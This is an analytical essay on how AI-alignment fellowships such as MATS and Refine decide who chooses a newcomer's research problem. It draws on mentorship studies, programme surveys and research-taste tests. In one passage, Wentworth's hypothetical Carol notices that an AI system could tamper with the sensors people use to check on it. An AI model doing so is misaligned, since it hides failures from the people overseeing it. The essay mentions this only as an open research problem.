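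The study tracks subfields rather than individual trainees, so it doesn't show that a student should avoid eminent mentors or that she will think more freely once hers has gone. The co-authors whose papers declined included colleagues of every kind, and the data don't show whether the former students among them found their own questions, followed someone else or published less. In earlier research that Azoulay and colleagues cite, a star's co-authors published less after the star died, particularly if their own separate work was on similar subjects. Staying close to a mentor's topics may therefore be most valuable while the mentor is around to help.

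### Causal claims with and without support

The broadest causal claim, that having better researchers around a doctoral student improves her career, is also the best supported. Waldinger's evidence for it is strong, at least for mathematicians in the 1920s and 1930s. There is also good evidence that a leading scientist's presence affects which approaches other people try. Some evidence suggests that short courses change mentors' behaviour, but it relies on reports from mentors and mentees. In an experiment in one business course, students did better work on ideas they chose, but the benefit vanished among those who had also picked their teammates.

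It is less certain whether mentors pass on their habits. The closest thing to a natural experiment is a Swedish finding about students who changed supervisors partway through their PhD. The longer the original supervisor had stayed, the more the students' risk-taking resembled that supervisor's. But a supervisor may leave because of a better offer or a failing project, and either could also affect how much risk the students take. A study of students whose supervisors died suddenly would avoid most of this problem.

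None of these researchers randomised how much a research supervisor decides, so the central claims about supervision style still rest on correlations. These include the claims that controlling supervisors reduce students' independence, that autonomy leads students to publish fewer papers at first but benefits them later, and that moving away from a mentor's topics leads to greater lifetime achievement. None of the experiments measured whether students became better at judging which problems matter.

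A trial could randomize supervision style while still letting students choose their mentors. A coin toss would decide whether the mentor assigned the first problem or commented on problems the student proposed. Both groups would have the same number of meetings, so that students who chose their own problems didn't also receive less advice. At the end, every student would propose several problems for a next project and say which was best and why. Experienced researchers who didn't know which group each student was in would rate the proposals and the reasons. The ratings would reflect the judges' biases, but they would be available in months instead of decades.

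Such a trial could be fairly small, because ratings carry more information than a yes-or-no outcome such as independence. With 283 pairs, the number Pfund et al. recruited, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. That is just above the unadjusted effect of choosing an idea on the business course and just below the adjusted one.

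## Who chooses the problem in alignment training programmes, and what the programmes have measured

No one has randomly assigned which alignment newcomers choose their own projects, but mentors already differ in how much choice they give. MATS is the best place to see this, because it publishes its mentors' plans and a good deal of data on its participants. It planned its summer 2026 fellowship for 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Each fellow joins a stream, a group working under one mentor or team of mentors, and applicants can usually read in advance how a stream's fellows will get their projects.

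### How fellows get a project

The stream descriptions that MATS published for 2026 cover nearly every arrangement between an assigned project and a free choice.

| How fellows get a project | Stream | Can fellows propose their own? |
|---|---|---|
| The mentors assign the direction | Cybersecurity benchmarks | Not mentioned |
| The mentors assign projects by default | Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit | Yes, by pitching to the mentors |
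| Teams pick from a fixed list | One Google DeepMind mentor | No, though they may get to adjust a listed project |
| Fellows choose from about five projects | Another Google DeepMind mentor | Yes, if the idea is promising and fits the mentor's interests |
| Fellows hear pitches, try projects for a week and state their preferences | Anthropic | Yes |
| Mentor and fellow settle on a topic together by week two | Theory of when people can justifiably trust AI | To some extent |
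| Fellows bring a question or sharpen one of three suggestions | A strategy stream | Yes, with the mentors' approval |

Fellows in most of these streams get some choice, but usually among ideas a mentor has already filtered. A fellow who picks one of five projects gets practice in comparing problems but not in coming up with them. In the strategy stream, by contrast, mentors ask applicants to sharpen or propose a question before they arrive. MATS's *Strategy and forecasting* says these mentors expect the best work to come from "self-directed fellows pursuing their own research taste". The mentors must still approve the project and may ask a fellow to change its scope.

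Fellows in Anthropic's stream see an unusually wide range of options. The researchers pitch projects at the start, and fellows have about a week to try some out before stating their preferences. From the second week, whoever pitched a project is its primary mentor and makes the main decisions at its key milestones. The pitches let newcomers hear several researchers argue for different problems, while a newcomer given a finished plan hears one argument at most. In a London theory stream, according to MATS, the mentor similarly discusses a few projects with each fellow and gives them time to work on each before they choose.

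Mentors have practical reasons to supply the projects. The main programme lasts 10 to 12 weeks, so a fellow who spent three weeks looking for a question would use up at least a quarter of it. The mentor who offers about five projects picks ones that seem important for safety and tractable, so that fellows have a good chance of finishing something. This is sensible for a short fellowship, but fellows miss much of the preparation that Mattsson and Shibayama linked to more novel work later.

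In a winter 2023-24 MATS survey, 95% of mentors said that supervising an additional scholar (as MATS then called its fellows) would leave less time for their own projects. These mentors have the same reason as Shibayama's professors to assign work that is useful to themselves. But far fewer mentors said the programme had advanced their own agenda than had expected it to, which MATS attributed mainly to first-time mentors expecting too much from ten weeks.

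### Choosing the topic and running the project

The mentor who proposes about five projects is also, by their own description, "generally quite hands-off". Once a fellow has chosen a project, the mentor expects the fellow to own it fully and ask for help when needed. They meet for 30 to 60 minutes a week, and the mentor tells fellows to treat suggestions as advice, "not orders". The cybersecurity mentors give fellows less choice at the start, since they assign the direction, but they promise "significant tactical freedom" within it.

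Two other streams describe project selection in the same way, each saying in one line that the mentor will talk through ideas with the fellow, but they differ in how involved the mentor is. In the stream on shard theory, an account of how values form in a trained system, fellows are expected to mostly figure things out on their own between meetings. Arthur Conmy, who runs a stream on interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), enjoys being "pretty involved in projects" and finds it easier to steer them than to teach someone to work fast.

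| | Mentor more involved day to day | Fellow decides more day to day |
|---|---|---|
| **Mentor supplies the projects** | Fixed list, with sprints, deadlines and milestones | About five projects from a hands-off mentor |
| **Mentor and fellow discuss ideas** | Arthur Conmy's stream | Shard theory stream |

The mentor who offers a fixed list of five projects expects fellows to run experiments and settle the low-level details fairly independently. This mentor and the shard theory stream could both be called "hands-off", even though their fellows get quite different amounts of practice in choosing problems.

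These descriptions are also plans that mentors wrote to attract applicants, and may differ from what happens later. The winter 2023-24 review has some evidence on what scholars experienced. Mentors most commonly "shaped" their scholars' research, while some were more directive and assigned topics or presented a list. The median scholar reported communicating with their mentor for two hours a week.

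Scholars' comments in the review are mixed on which arrangement works best. One said that having a mentor who knew the project only at a high level was great for intellectual freedom, but would have liked the mentor to be more involved. Another found the direction too open-ended and felt mostly on their own. A third said their mentor gave consistently good advice about directions, and thought their research would have been far less valuable without it. These comments fit Kam's finding that students need different amounts of help, though they are only a handful that MATS selected from a cohort of 63.

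A fellow's freedom can also grow over time. MATS says that fellows gradually become more independent during the main programme, and it offers some of them an extension of 6 to 12 months. In winter 2023-24 it accepted 36 of the 50 scholars who applied, and their mentors met them less often than before. This is roughly what Gurr means by scaffolding. Many fellows may therefore first choose a problem independently after the main programme, when MATS has already finished its end-of-programme surveys.

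### Refine and other programmes

In 2022 the London AI safety company Conjecture ran Refine, a fellowship that paid newcomers for about three months to develop their own research directions, without requiring them to work on the company's projects. The fellows did conceptual alignment research, which tries to work out what the alignment problem is and what a solution would look like. The organiser wanted to produce researchers with "radically different agendas" rather than more people to follow established ones.

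By that standard, the organiser scored the first cohort 0 out of 5 in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022). Two participants were pursuing their own research bets, but these weren't radically different from existing approaches. One was still building an agenda, one had found a neglected opportunity to help the field grow, and one felt they needed more skills before working on alignment directly.

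The score depends heavily on which outcome is counted. Two of the five participants had become independent and a third was working towards it, but none had the degree of originality the organiser was looking for. Five people are too few to show that the approach can't work. If each participant had a 20% chance of developing a radically new agenda, a cohort of five would still produce no such agenda about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33).

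The organiser blamed recruitment, selection and teaching rather than participants' freedom to choose their agenda. Refine had advertised on websites and chat groups popular with effective altruists and rationalists, so the applicants resembled each other and there was little chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist. The organiser thought they could have selected harder for people who generate their own ideas, tolerate the strains of independent work, and change their minds. They also thought the teaching came too late, and would have started with a broad tour of existing research, explicit exercises, and an effort to find holes in participants' models of alignment. These changes would give participants more guidance but still let them choose their agenda.

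The organiser also came to doubt Refine's goal, because training people to find new directions leaves the hardest question, what needs to be done to solve alignment, to the next generation. They preferred to work on that question themselves and planned no further cohorts. Still, all five participants said they would highly recommend the programme, and together they published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. Refine had no comparison group, so nobody knows whether the same five people would have become more or less original under a mentor with a list of projects.

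AFFINE, an intensive alignment seminar, relies less on any single mentor. Participants teach one another and can also discuss research methods one-to-one with mentors. They focus on the deep difficulties of the alignment problem and on what the organisers call "frame-finding". Peers who all came to alignment through the same communities may still share a bias, as Refine's participants may have.

### The chain of trust

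MATS influences what fellows work on long before they meet a mentor. MATS calls its selection process a "chain of trust", in which staff choose advisers, the advisers help choose mentors, the mentors choose fellows, and the fellows often choose projects. MATS oversees each step, but its staff don't have to be experts in every kind of safety research.

For winter 2024-25, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for 223 scholars in total, but MATS expected to have room for 80. Twelve advisers rated the applicants from 1 to 10. MATS generally accepted those who averaged 7 or more, and took some of those between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied. The table shows how this selection changed the balance of topics.

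| Research area | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Scholars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 17 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 18 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Theory of AI agents | 15 | 6 | 10 |

MATS accepted 61% of the applicants who worked on oversight and control but only 29% of those who worked on interpretability. This was partly deliberate. In winter 2023-24, 52% of scholars' final presentations had featured interpretability. MATS thought mechanistic interpretability was over-represented and said it would shift places towards evaluations, oversight and control. A year later, 23% of scholars had an interpretability mentor. The 52% figure is based on presentations and the 23% figure on mentors' areas, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the shift is large and didn't require any mentor to become more or less directive.

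MATS had about 60 scholars in a field of roughly 500 technical researchers, and it worried that supporting too many mentors with one style of research could accidentally steer the whole field. A commenter on MATS's review pointed out that another programme, the ERA fellowship, planned to have two-thirds of its fellows work on governance, including technical governance. Two newcomers with similar interests could therefore end up working on very different problems depending on which fellowship accepted them.

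MATS chose twelve advisers with a range of views to rate mentor applicants, and the median applicant had ratings from four of them. Most advisers concentrated on applicants in their own area, which makes each rating better informed but also makes an applicant's reviewers more likely to share assumptions about what matters. MATS acknowledged that its advisers might have lingering biases, and it accepted some lower-rated mentors partly for that reason. It has since named ten of the twelve advisers, after a reader objected that outsiders couldn't judge the process from summary statistics.

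By the time a fellow and a mentor discuss a project, the fellow has already chosen a research area, applied to that mentor's stream and been accepted. Finding that fellows work on topics close to their mentors' would therefore be weak evidence that mentors had changed anyone's interests.

### Self-rated gains in research taste

MATS is one of the few programmes to have asked participants directly about research taste. In winter 2023-24, scholars rated themselves out of 10 on four skills at the beginning and end of the programme, and mentors rated the scholars on the same scale halfway through.

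| Skill | What scholars rated | Average change | Mentors' average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Understanding of major alignment organisations' agendas | +1.93 | 6.9 |
| Depth | Technical skills for their own research direction | +1.53 | 7.4 |
| Research taste | Ability to revise a research direction independently | +1.35 | 7.2 |
| Theory of change | Understanding of AI risk, and ability to make useful plans from it | +1.25 | 7.0 |

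Breadth improved most, which isn't surprising, because ten weeks of talks and conversations is enough for a newcomer to learn what the main organisations are doing. But the gains on different scales aren't strictly comparable, since nobody knows whether a point of breadth is as hard to gain as a point of taste.

The question about taste mostly measures how well a scholar can manage a project. A scholar who needed a lot of guidance would score 1, one who could tell when she was stuck but not necessarily find a better direction would score 5, and one who could usually find and pursue fruitful directions by herself would score 8. This is close to Nanda's broad sense of taste, but it also measures independence, and it doesn't cover whether the original problem was worth choosing. The question about theory of change is closer to problem selection, because it covers whether scholars can explain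 why their research would make good outcomes from AI more likely. Scholars reported their smallest gain on that question.

Some scholars rated themselves lower at the end than at the beginning. MATS suggests that they may have judged themselves inconsistently because they couldn't see their earlier answers, or may have realised how much they didn't know. As in Pfund's trial of mentor training, the 1.35-point gain could therefore understate what scholars learned, or overstate it if they wanted to believe the ten weeks had been worthwhile.

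The mentors rated each skill only once, so their ratings can't show whether scholars improved. A mentor may also rate a scholar's taste highly because the scholar agrees with them.

Halfway through, scholars also had to submit a research plan stating the risk their project addressed, how the project would reduce it and what they would do. Ten former participants graded the plans, and the median score was 76 out of 100. Outside grading of a written argument is a better test than a self-rating, but a scholar with an assigned project was defending her mentor's choice of problem, so a high mark might show only that she understood the reasons for it. There was also no plan from the first week to compare with.

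The winter cohort also had weekly discussion groups on AI strategy, including one on how to prioritise safety research. The median scholar went to four of the seven, and more than half would have preferred fewer. Some found the material basic, and one found it hard to spare half a day as deadlines approached. MATS decided to make the groups optional. When a project is due in a few weeks, scholars seem to put it ahead of explicit teaching about which problems matter.

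### What former participants report

In 2024, MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes and got 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 78% were working on alignment (49% in a job or internship, 29% independently), and 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme. Most of those who had published thought the work possibly or probably wouldn't have happened without MATS.

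The response rate leaves a lot of room for error. It implies about 157 former participants, of whom 56 said they were working on alignment. The true share would be 36% if none of the non-respondents were working on alignment, and 90% if all of them were. It is probably well inside that range, but people who have left the field have less reason to fill in a survey about it.

Neither percentage measures taste, since someone can have a job in alignment and still work on an unimportant problem. The written comments are more relevant. One person said the most valuable part had been "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers", mainly through mentorship. Another called learning about the field "an osmosis process" that was hard to credit to anyone in particular. Both comments resemble Polanyi's description of apprenticeship, and neither person could easily have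 known whether the views they absorbed were right. More participants called their peers a significant or the most valuable part of MATS (82%) than said the same of mentorship (72%).

A 2025 survey had 123 respondents, who again chose whether to take part. MATS reports that they most often attributed the programme's effect on their careers to better research or technical skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). According to the accompanying summary, connections and credentials mattered more than skills, but this fits the counts only if the last three are added together. The skills category includes programming as well as judgement, so the survey can't show how many respondents thought their taste had improved.

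### A test of taste for applicants

The most detailed recent figures come from a MATS (2026) analysis of applications and evaluations from five cohorts. The analysis names no author, but someone at MATS or working for it presumably wrote it, since it uses internal records and recommends changes to the next selection round. It deals mainly with whom to admit rather than what fellows learn.

For MATS's summer 2026 programme, 393 applicants took a test of research taste in which they evaluated an imaginary research direction involving nanobots. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares their scores with whether any stream put them on its ranked list of people it might accept. Mentors ranked 47% of applicants whose answers exceeded expectations, 28% of those who met them, 21% of those who came near and 12% of those who fell below.

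The test still separates applicants only modestly. In a random pair of one ranked and one unranked applicant, the ranked one would have the higher score about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A composite score based on research experience, technical ability and soft skills did about as well, at 62%. The two scores had almost no correlation with each other (0.03), so the test isn't just another measure of experience. MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* reports a correlation of 0.64 between scores on the test's two halves, so the scores aren't just noise.

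Whether the test measures good judgement is less clear. Mentors who ranked high scorers may have agreed with the test's idea of taste, or they may have seen the scores and used them. MATS flagged 24 applicants for misusing AI tools, and their average score was about the same as the top group's. Mentors ranked only three of the 24. AI tools can apparently help an applicant score as well on the test as someone with excellent taste.

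MATS has continued to use tests of this kind. In a later application round, it told applicants for experimental research that they would take one or two standardised assessments of research taste and technical skill. But it seems to assess taste less closely once the programme begins. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* describes mentors as rating fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission. In winter 2023-24, mentors had rated taste separately.

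Adding taste back to that list might not help much, because mentors who rate a fellow highly on one of the four qualities tend to rate her highly on the others. A single overall factor accounts for 60 to 70% of the variation in their scores. MATS calls this a halo effect. A mentor who is pleased with a fellow's experiments would probably give her good marks for taste too, even if someone else had thought of them.

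### The missing comparison

None of these surveys or evaluations links who chose a fellow's project to what she worked on afterwards, how original that work was, or how well she judged problems. The 2024 survey, which comes closest to comparing mentors, found that those who provided less value generally had very little time for their scholars or less mentoring experience.

MATS has already collected some of the data needed for such a comparison. Its winter 2023-24 review reports how strongly mentors influenced the choice of project and how much scholars thought their taste had improved, but it doesn't compare the two. Mentors "shaped" the projects of most of the about 60 scholars, so the groups with the most and least mentor influence would have been small.

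The test for applicants could provide a better measure. If fellows took another version of it at the end of the programme, MATS could compare how much fellows improved when they were given a project and when they proposed their own. With a cohort of 120 split evenly between the two groups, MATS would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation. That would be a large effect for ten or twelve weeks of mentoring, so MATS would probably need to combine several cohorts to detect a smaller one. MATS says it now plans three cohorts a year.

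A before-and-after test would still need a comparison group to show how much MATS improves scholars' taste. In winter 2023-24, 24% of scholars said that without the programme they would most likely have done alignment research on their own, and another 13% said they would have done it with a mentor, so many of them would have learned something anyway. Of about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, MATS made offers to about 120 and put about 63 more on a waiting list. People on that list who never got a place would be a much fairer comparison than applicants in general.

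It would be hard to compare one kind of mentor with another by their trainees' research taste, because mentors look for different people and a difference between streams could be a selection effect. Neel Nanda, for example, chose ten of 30 trainees in winter 2023-24, mainly on their performance in a research sprint. The strategy stream wants fellows who arrive with "inner conviction" about where to start, and the London theory stream prefers people who can do productive research without a formal problem statement. The mentor with the fixed list asks for strong engineering and teamwork.

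## How far the doctoral evidence applies to choosing alignment problems

Anyone designing an alignment fellowship has to rely on studies of doctoral students, most of whom trained for years in established scientific fields. Alignment training is much shorter, and the field is small. Its mentors disagree about what matters, and it is hard to check whether a project reduced risk from AI. Some of these differences favour more direction from mentors, and others favour less.

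### Three months instead of several years

Fellows in a short programme have less time to choose their own problem. Three weeks spent looking for a question take up less than 2% of a four-year PhD but a quarter of a 12-week programme. In Japan, autonomy seemed to reduce doctoral students' output somewhat early on and to help them years later. A fellow who needs work to show employers in month four would have the full early drop in output but not yet the later benefit.

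A mentor's direction probably also does less harm in a short programme. The life scientists who became less original had stayed on their first topic for years, and the Swedish students' attitude to risk resembled their first supervisor's more closely the longer that supervisor had stayed. Twelve weeks on a mentor's project are unlikely to give a fellow lasting habits, but by the same reasoning the fellow won't absorb much good judgement either.

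*An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers*, addressed to MATS under an earlier name, makes a similar point. Universities expect students to pick up good research methodology by "osmosis" from advisors and peers. The letter's writer thinks this is unreliable even over several years, because it depends so much on the advisor, and even less suitable for a programme of several months. The writer proposed teaching philosophy of science, methodology and research strategy directly, in seminars. MATS replied that it had already run workshops on research strategy and given scholars one-to-one support from dedicated staff. Such teaching doesn't require a mentor to be directive or hands-off, but it takes time that scholars could spend on projects, as MATS's discussion groups on AI strategy did.

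AI experiments are quick, so the difference in length between a fellowship and a PhD matters less than it seems to. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* notes that publishable results in biology or astrophysics can take an entire six-year PhD. A fellow may decide what to try next more often in three months than a biologist does in a year. That should help her learn to design experiments, but she won't find out any sooner whether the problem was worth working on.

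In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. Their organisations also wanted to observe candidates for longer than three months, because a project of that length often doesn't show whether a researcher is independent or works well only under close supervision. If the mentor makes all the decisions, employers have even less evidence of the researcher's independence.

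### Mentors who disagree about what matters

A chemistry student who learns to predict her supervisor's verdicts probably also learns something about how other chemists would judge. An alignment fellow can be less sure of this, because alignment researchers disagree about which work is worth doing. Wentworth thinks most of the field is working on easy problems and that physicists have the best chance of making progress on the hard ones. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues for scepticism about elaborate mathematics, on the grounds that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments and that alignment will probably go the same way. Even a fellow who learned one of these approaches very well would have poor taste by the standards of the other.

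Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how much safety researchers agree about particular projects. They recruited ten researchers from MATS and the research centre Constellation, with between six months and four years of experience. An AI model wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. Baig and colleagues then checked how often members of one pair preferred the same proposals as members of the other.

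The researchers agreed 53% of the time before the discussion and 49% afterward, about the rate expected by chance. Agreement reached 68% only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

This was a hard test because the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, with 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes of discussion for every 15. The same model also wrote all the proposals, so few may have been clearly good or clearly bad. More experienced mentors might agree more often. Agreement was about 77% on 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher had confidently scored one at least two points above the other.

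Low agreement also doesn't make a single mentor's opinion worthless. Suppose that one of two proposals really is better, and that each rater independently picks it with probability p. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If raters agree 53% of the time, each is right about 62% of the time, and if they agree 68% of the time, each is right 80% of the time. A majority of three raters who are each right 62% of the time would be right about 68% of the time. This calculation is too optimistic if raters share a bias, since they will then agree more often without being right more often. Agreement of 53% is also so close to 50% that the researchers may have been guessing.

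The disagreement is therefore a good reason for a fellow to hear from several mentors, but a much weaker reason to let her choose a problem alone, because a newcomer's judgement is presumably no better than theirs.

### Success that nobody may observe

Researchers who study doctoral students count papers, citations, grants, promotions and prizes. An alignment project succeeds if it makes a catastrophe less likely, and nobody can observe how likely the catastrophe would have been without it. Substitute measures are hard to find. For example, Mahajan and colleagues' *TastyBench* (2025) tested AI models' research taste by asking which papers would gain citations fastest, but its authors suspected that citations were a flawed proxy.

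In the earlier model of a mentor's bias, the student's own results came slowly but were unbiased, so they eventually taught her more than her mentor's ratings. An alignment fellow may never get such results, so she has to rely on mentors more than a biologist would and has less chance of discovering that they are wrong. This makes good mentors more valuable and bad ones more harmful, so the lack of results doesn't clearly favour either style of supervision.

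Rewarding visible results can also keep the wrong people in the field. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who each have a few months. Alice works on getting an AI system to reveal what it knows. She learns why this is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides to help a human judge. He gets some small but visible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. If this happens across the field, most of the people left will be working on easy problems, whether or not those are the important ones. Wentworth accepts that the easy problems could be the right ones.

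A mentor who picks projects that fellows can finish in 12 weeks will probably train more Bobs. But a fellow who chooses her own project has the same reason to pick something easy, because she knows employers want to see results. MATS's interviewees put great weight on endorsements from colleagues they trust, so a mentor might keep Alice in the field by writing that she had understood a hard problem and stopped at the right time.

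### A few mentors and many careers

Alignment is small enough for a few mentors' views to change what the whole field works on, whereas a biology professor with odd views about what matters influences only a few students in a very large field. Transformer describes researchers and funders living and working in a small number of buildings, and a close-knit group of donors with ties to effective altruism paying for several training programmes. It warns that a few ideas could dominate the field's priorities.

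Its main example is mechanistic interpretability. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed the surge to the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Some academic researchers complained that eager trainees were reinventing existing methods because they didn't engage with the usual academic venues. Insularity also has advantages. People who know each other can share results quickly, and some researchers believe they have only a few years left to be useful.

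Mentors who direct closely spread their own agendas. But giving newcomers freedom makes the field more varied only if they bring different ideas, and Refine's organiser found that applicants recruited from the same communities resembled each other. Fifty closely directive mentors, each with a different agenda, might produce more variety than 100 fellows who were free to choose their own problems but had all read the same introductory material. The field's small size is therefore mainly a reason to choose a wide range of mentors.

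People also disagree about how much variety the field needs. *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* suggests that, with limited time and resources, five to seven conceptual approaches to alignment would be enough, or perhaps fewer. A MATS staff member replied that there is some chance the field needs a radically new approach.

### The case for early direction

Deference means adopting another person's judgement of what matters in place of your own. Supporters of early direction think newcomers should begin with a good deal of it. A newcomer's first ideas are usually weak because she doesn't know what others have tried or why it failed. An experienced mentor often has more good projects than time to do them. Giving the newcomer one of these projects gets useful work done and lets her learn what a good project is like by working on one.

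MATS staff go further and argue that learning from mentors helps people become original. They have generally refused scholars without a mentor because they consider mentors' accumulated knowledge extremely useful for getting strong, original researchers started. Without it, novices may all make the same basic mistakes.

MATS staff worry that a growing field will fill up with naive and overconfident opinions if newcomers don't learn what experts think, and that nobody will question the existing approaches if everyone defers to the experts. MATS therefore selects people who can learn a mentor's view of the field, then has them examine their assumptions and debate with peers. One reader thought that even this conceded too much to the critics of deference. The reader argued that newcomers often become naive by relying on other inexperienced people, and that anyone who thinks the field is making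 progress should expect experienced researchers to be worth deferring to, at least initially.

Deference went well for Neel Nanda. When he joined Anthropic to work on interpretability with Chris Olah, he wasn't sure it was his best option, but within months he was glad he had joined. A researcher at OpenAI had told him that people can form clear views of their own gradually while working among other researchers. But people who deferred to a mentor and regretted it are less likely to write about it.

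How much a newcomer should defer to experts depends partly on the job they want. Nanda has agreed that people who want to lead alignment research should form an "inside view", an opinion based on their own reasoning about the problem, even if it is no more accurate than an expert's. Someone in operations or policy may do fine without one.

The weakest part of the case for mentors choosing problems is the assumption that a mentor should choose because a new researcher's ideas are worse. The new researcher could learn a lot from pursuing a weak idea for two weeks and dropping it. In Japan, professors' originality passed on only to students who had plenty of autonomy, which suggests that following a mentor's decisions is not enough to make a student original.

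### The case for early independence

If the field's present agendas are mistaken, directed training produces more people who make the same mistake. Wentworth describes how this could happen without anyone noticing. Carol, another of his imaginary newcomers, sees that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, which would make some failures undetectable. She wonders how to manage without trustworthy sensors, can't see where to start, and goes back to an easier problem. Her friends treat the easier work as useful, so she never thinks about what she avoided. A mentor who had done the same years earlier would be unlikely to stop her.

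Freedom wouldn't help Carol much, though, since no mentor told her to turn back. Wentworth's remedy in *The Field of AI Alignment* is to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc and have them form a community mostly separate from the current field. He has tried training people without that background and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study.

In the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment*, he explains that people usually start on a hard problem by noticing that it resembles something they already know, then borrowing the tools that worked there. He thinks a newcomer could in principle learn the large majority of what she needs by studying alone, if she could stay motivated. He suggests practising for a while on some interesting new problems, preferably outside AI. If he is right, whether a project is assigned or self-chosen makes little difference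 over 12 weeks, because most fellows aren't yet equipped for the hard problems.

Much depends on whether the field has chosen its problems badly, which Wentworth mostly assumes in that post. A later reviewer on LessWrong replied that much of what he calls avoidance is sensible prioritisation of problems people can make progress on, and that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS scholars. Another found his account of people flinching from hard problems insightful, but thought researchers with well-developed taste could do great work by following their curiosity, without trying to solve the whole problem directly.

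The open letter to MATS also argued that newcomers were following the wrong agenda by paying too much attention to language models, which another kind of AI might soon replace. It cites a prediction by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that nobody would be using models of the current type in five years. Language models have since become far more capable, so scholars who followed their mentors into studying them seem to have made a reasonable bet. Criticism of a field's consensus can be mistaken too, and a newcomer who rejects her mentor's agenda usually does so on someone else's advice.

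The letter's writer agreed in the discussion that philosophy of science matters much less for people who join a team with a clear agenda. People who work alone or found organisations have to plan their own strategy. The two camps are therefore partly talking about different careers, and MATS trains people for both.

### Direction that the mentor gradually withdraws

Scaffolding appeals to people on both sides because the newcomer gets the mentor's knowledge first and practice in choosing problems later. The Aarhus results on advising and controlling fit scaffolding, as does the finding that life scientists benefited, up to a point, from time on their first topic.

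But these researchers didn't test gradual withdrawal. In Japan, professors gave a single rating for each part of a student's role in research. A student with a score of 0.6 might have had that much autonomy throughout, or started at 0.2 and finished at 1. The data can't distinguish between the two, so they can't show whether gradual withdrawal works better than constant autonomy. Gradual withdrawal is also largely untested in alignment. MATS gives fellows more independence over time, but it hasn't compared them with fellows whose mentors kept the same level of control.

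The reverse order is plausible too. A fellow could start with her own idea, watch it fail, and then join her mentor's project with a better sense of what makes it good. If her mentor assigns the first project instead, she may absorb the mentor's questions and then choose the obvious next step as her "own" idea. A fellow has time for only two or three projects, so the order could matter a lot, but nobody knows which is better.

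### When AI does the routine work

Newcomers often start with routine projects, such as repeating an experiment on another model or extending a published result. AI agents do a growing share of this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that the company's agents finished 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% seven months earlier. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The mix of tasks changed over the period, so better choices about what to delegate may explain some of the gain.

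Safety organisations expect this to change whom they hire. In MATS's interviews, they mostly wanted "iterators", who can quickly run experiments on an established agenda. But a majority of the technical organisations expected "connectors", who create new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over the iteration. Within two to five years, organisations expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution and more with research taste and strategic judgement. These forecasts come from a small group, and MATS hasn't formally checked the accuracy of those it collected in 2024. If they are right, a fellow who learns only to carry out her mentor's plans is preparing for a job that may soon be rare.

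AI may become good at choosing problems as well. The Rundown AI describes interviews in which OpenAI researchers criticised agents' research judgement and said that people came up with the ideas they discussed from the model GPT-6 Astra. However, they said the company's coding agent had helped to generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, and one had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last.

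AI has done best on research where somebody can check the answer. In one study, Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to fix ten kinds of alignment failure and scored their attempts on benchmarks. On deception, the agents' best method beat ideas from experienced researchers. AI has done less well on open-ended research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers and concluded that they can't yet do this kind of work, though two papers are a small sample.

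Baig and colleagues also tested whether models could predict which safety proposals researchers preferred. On the 92 pairs with high agreement, the best model, Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with 77% for other researchers. Most models did little better than chance. A reader pointed out in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because the researchers had talked over their scores and the models hadn't. The post's author accepted that it would be more precise to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed the proposals. The test also measures only agreement with researchers, so a model that matched them perfectly would still make their mistakes.

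Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Those exploring new directions often asked ChatGPT what to investigate, while those with a specific question usually supplied the idea and asked for help refining or evaluating it. A fellow with a hands-off mentor might therefore get her problem from a model. Chen (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, found that strong models produce reasonable ideas, but from a narrower range than people do. If many fellows ask the same few models, they could end up with similar projects even without a mentor directing them.

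Whether AI agents remove the projects on which newcomers used to learn taste depends on what those projects taught. Someone who runs an experiment by hand makes dozens of small decisions and notices when a result looks odd, and she may miss out on both if an agent does the work. MATS's interviewees described something similar in software, where experienced engineers spot and correct badly designed AI code but junior engineers often accept it uncritically.

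But an agent also lets a newcomer try more ideas. If it halved the length of a two-week sprint, she would get twice as much practice deciding what to do next. Choosing what to work on may also become a larger part of research in general. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) report that AI has made some stages of research easier and moved the bottleneck to later ones, leaving scientists with a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

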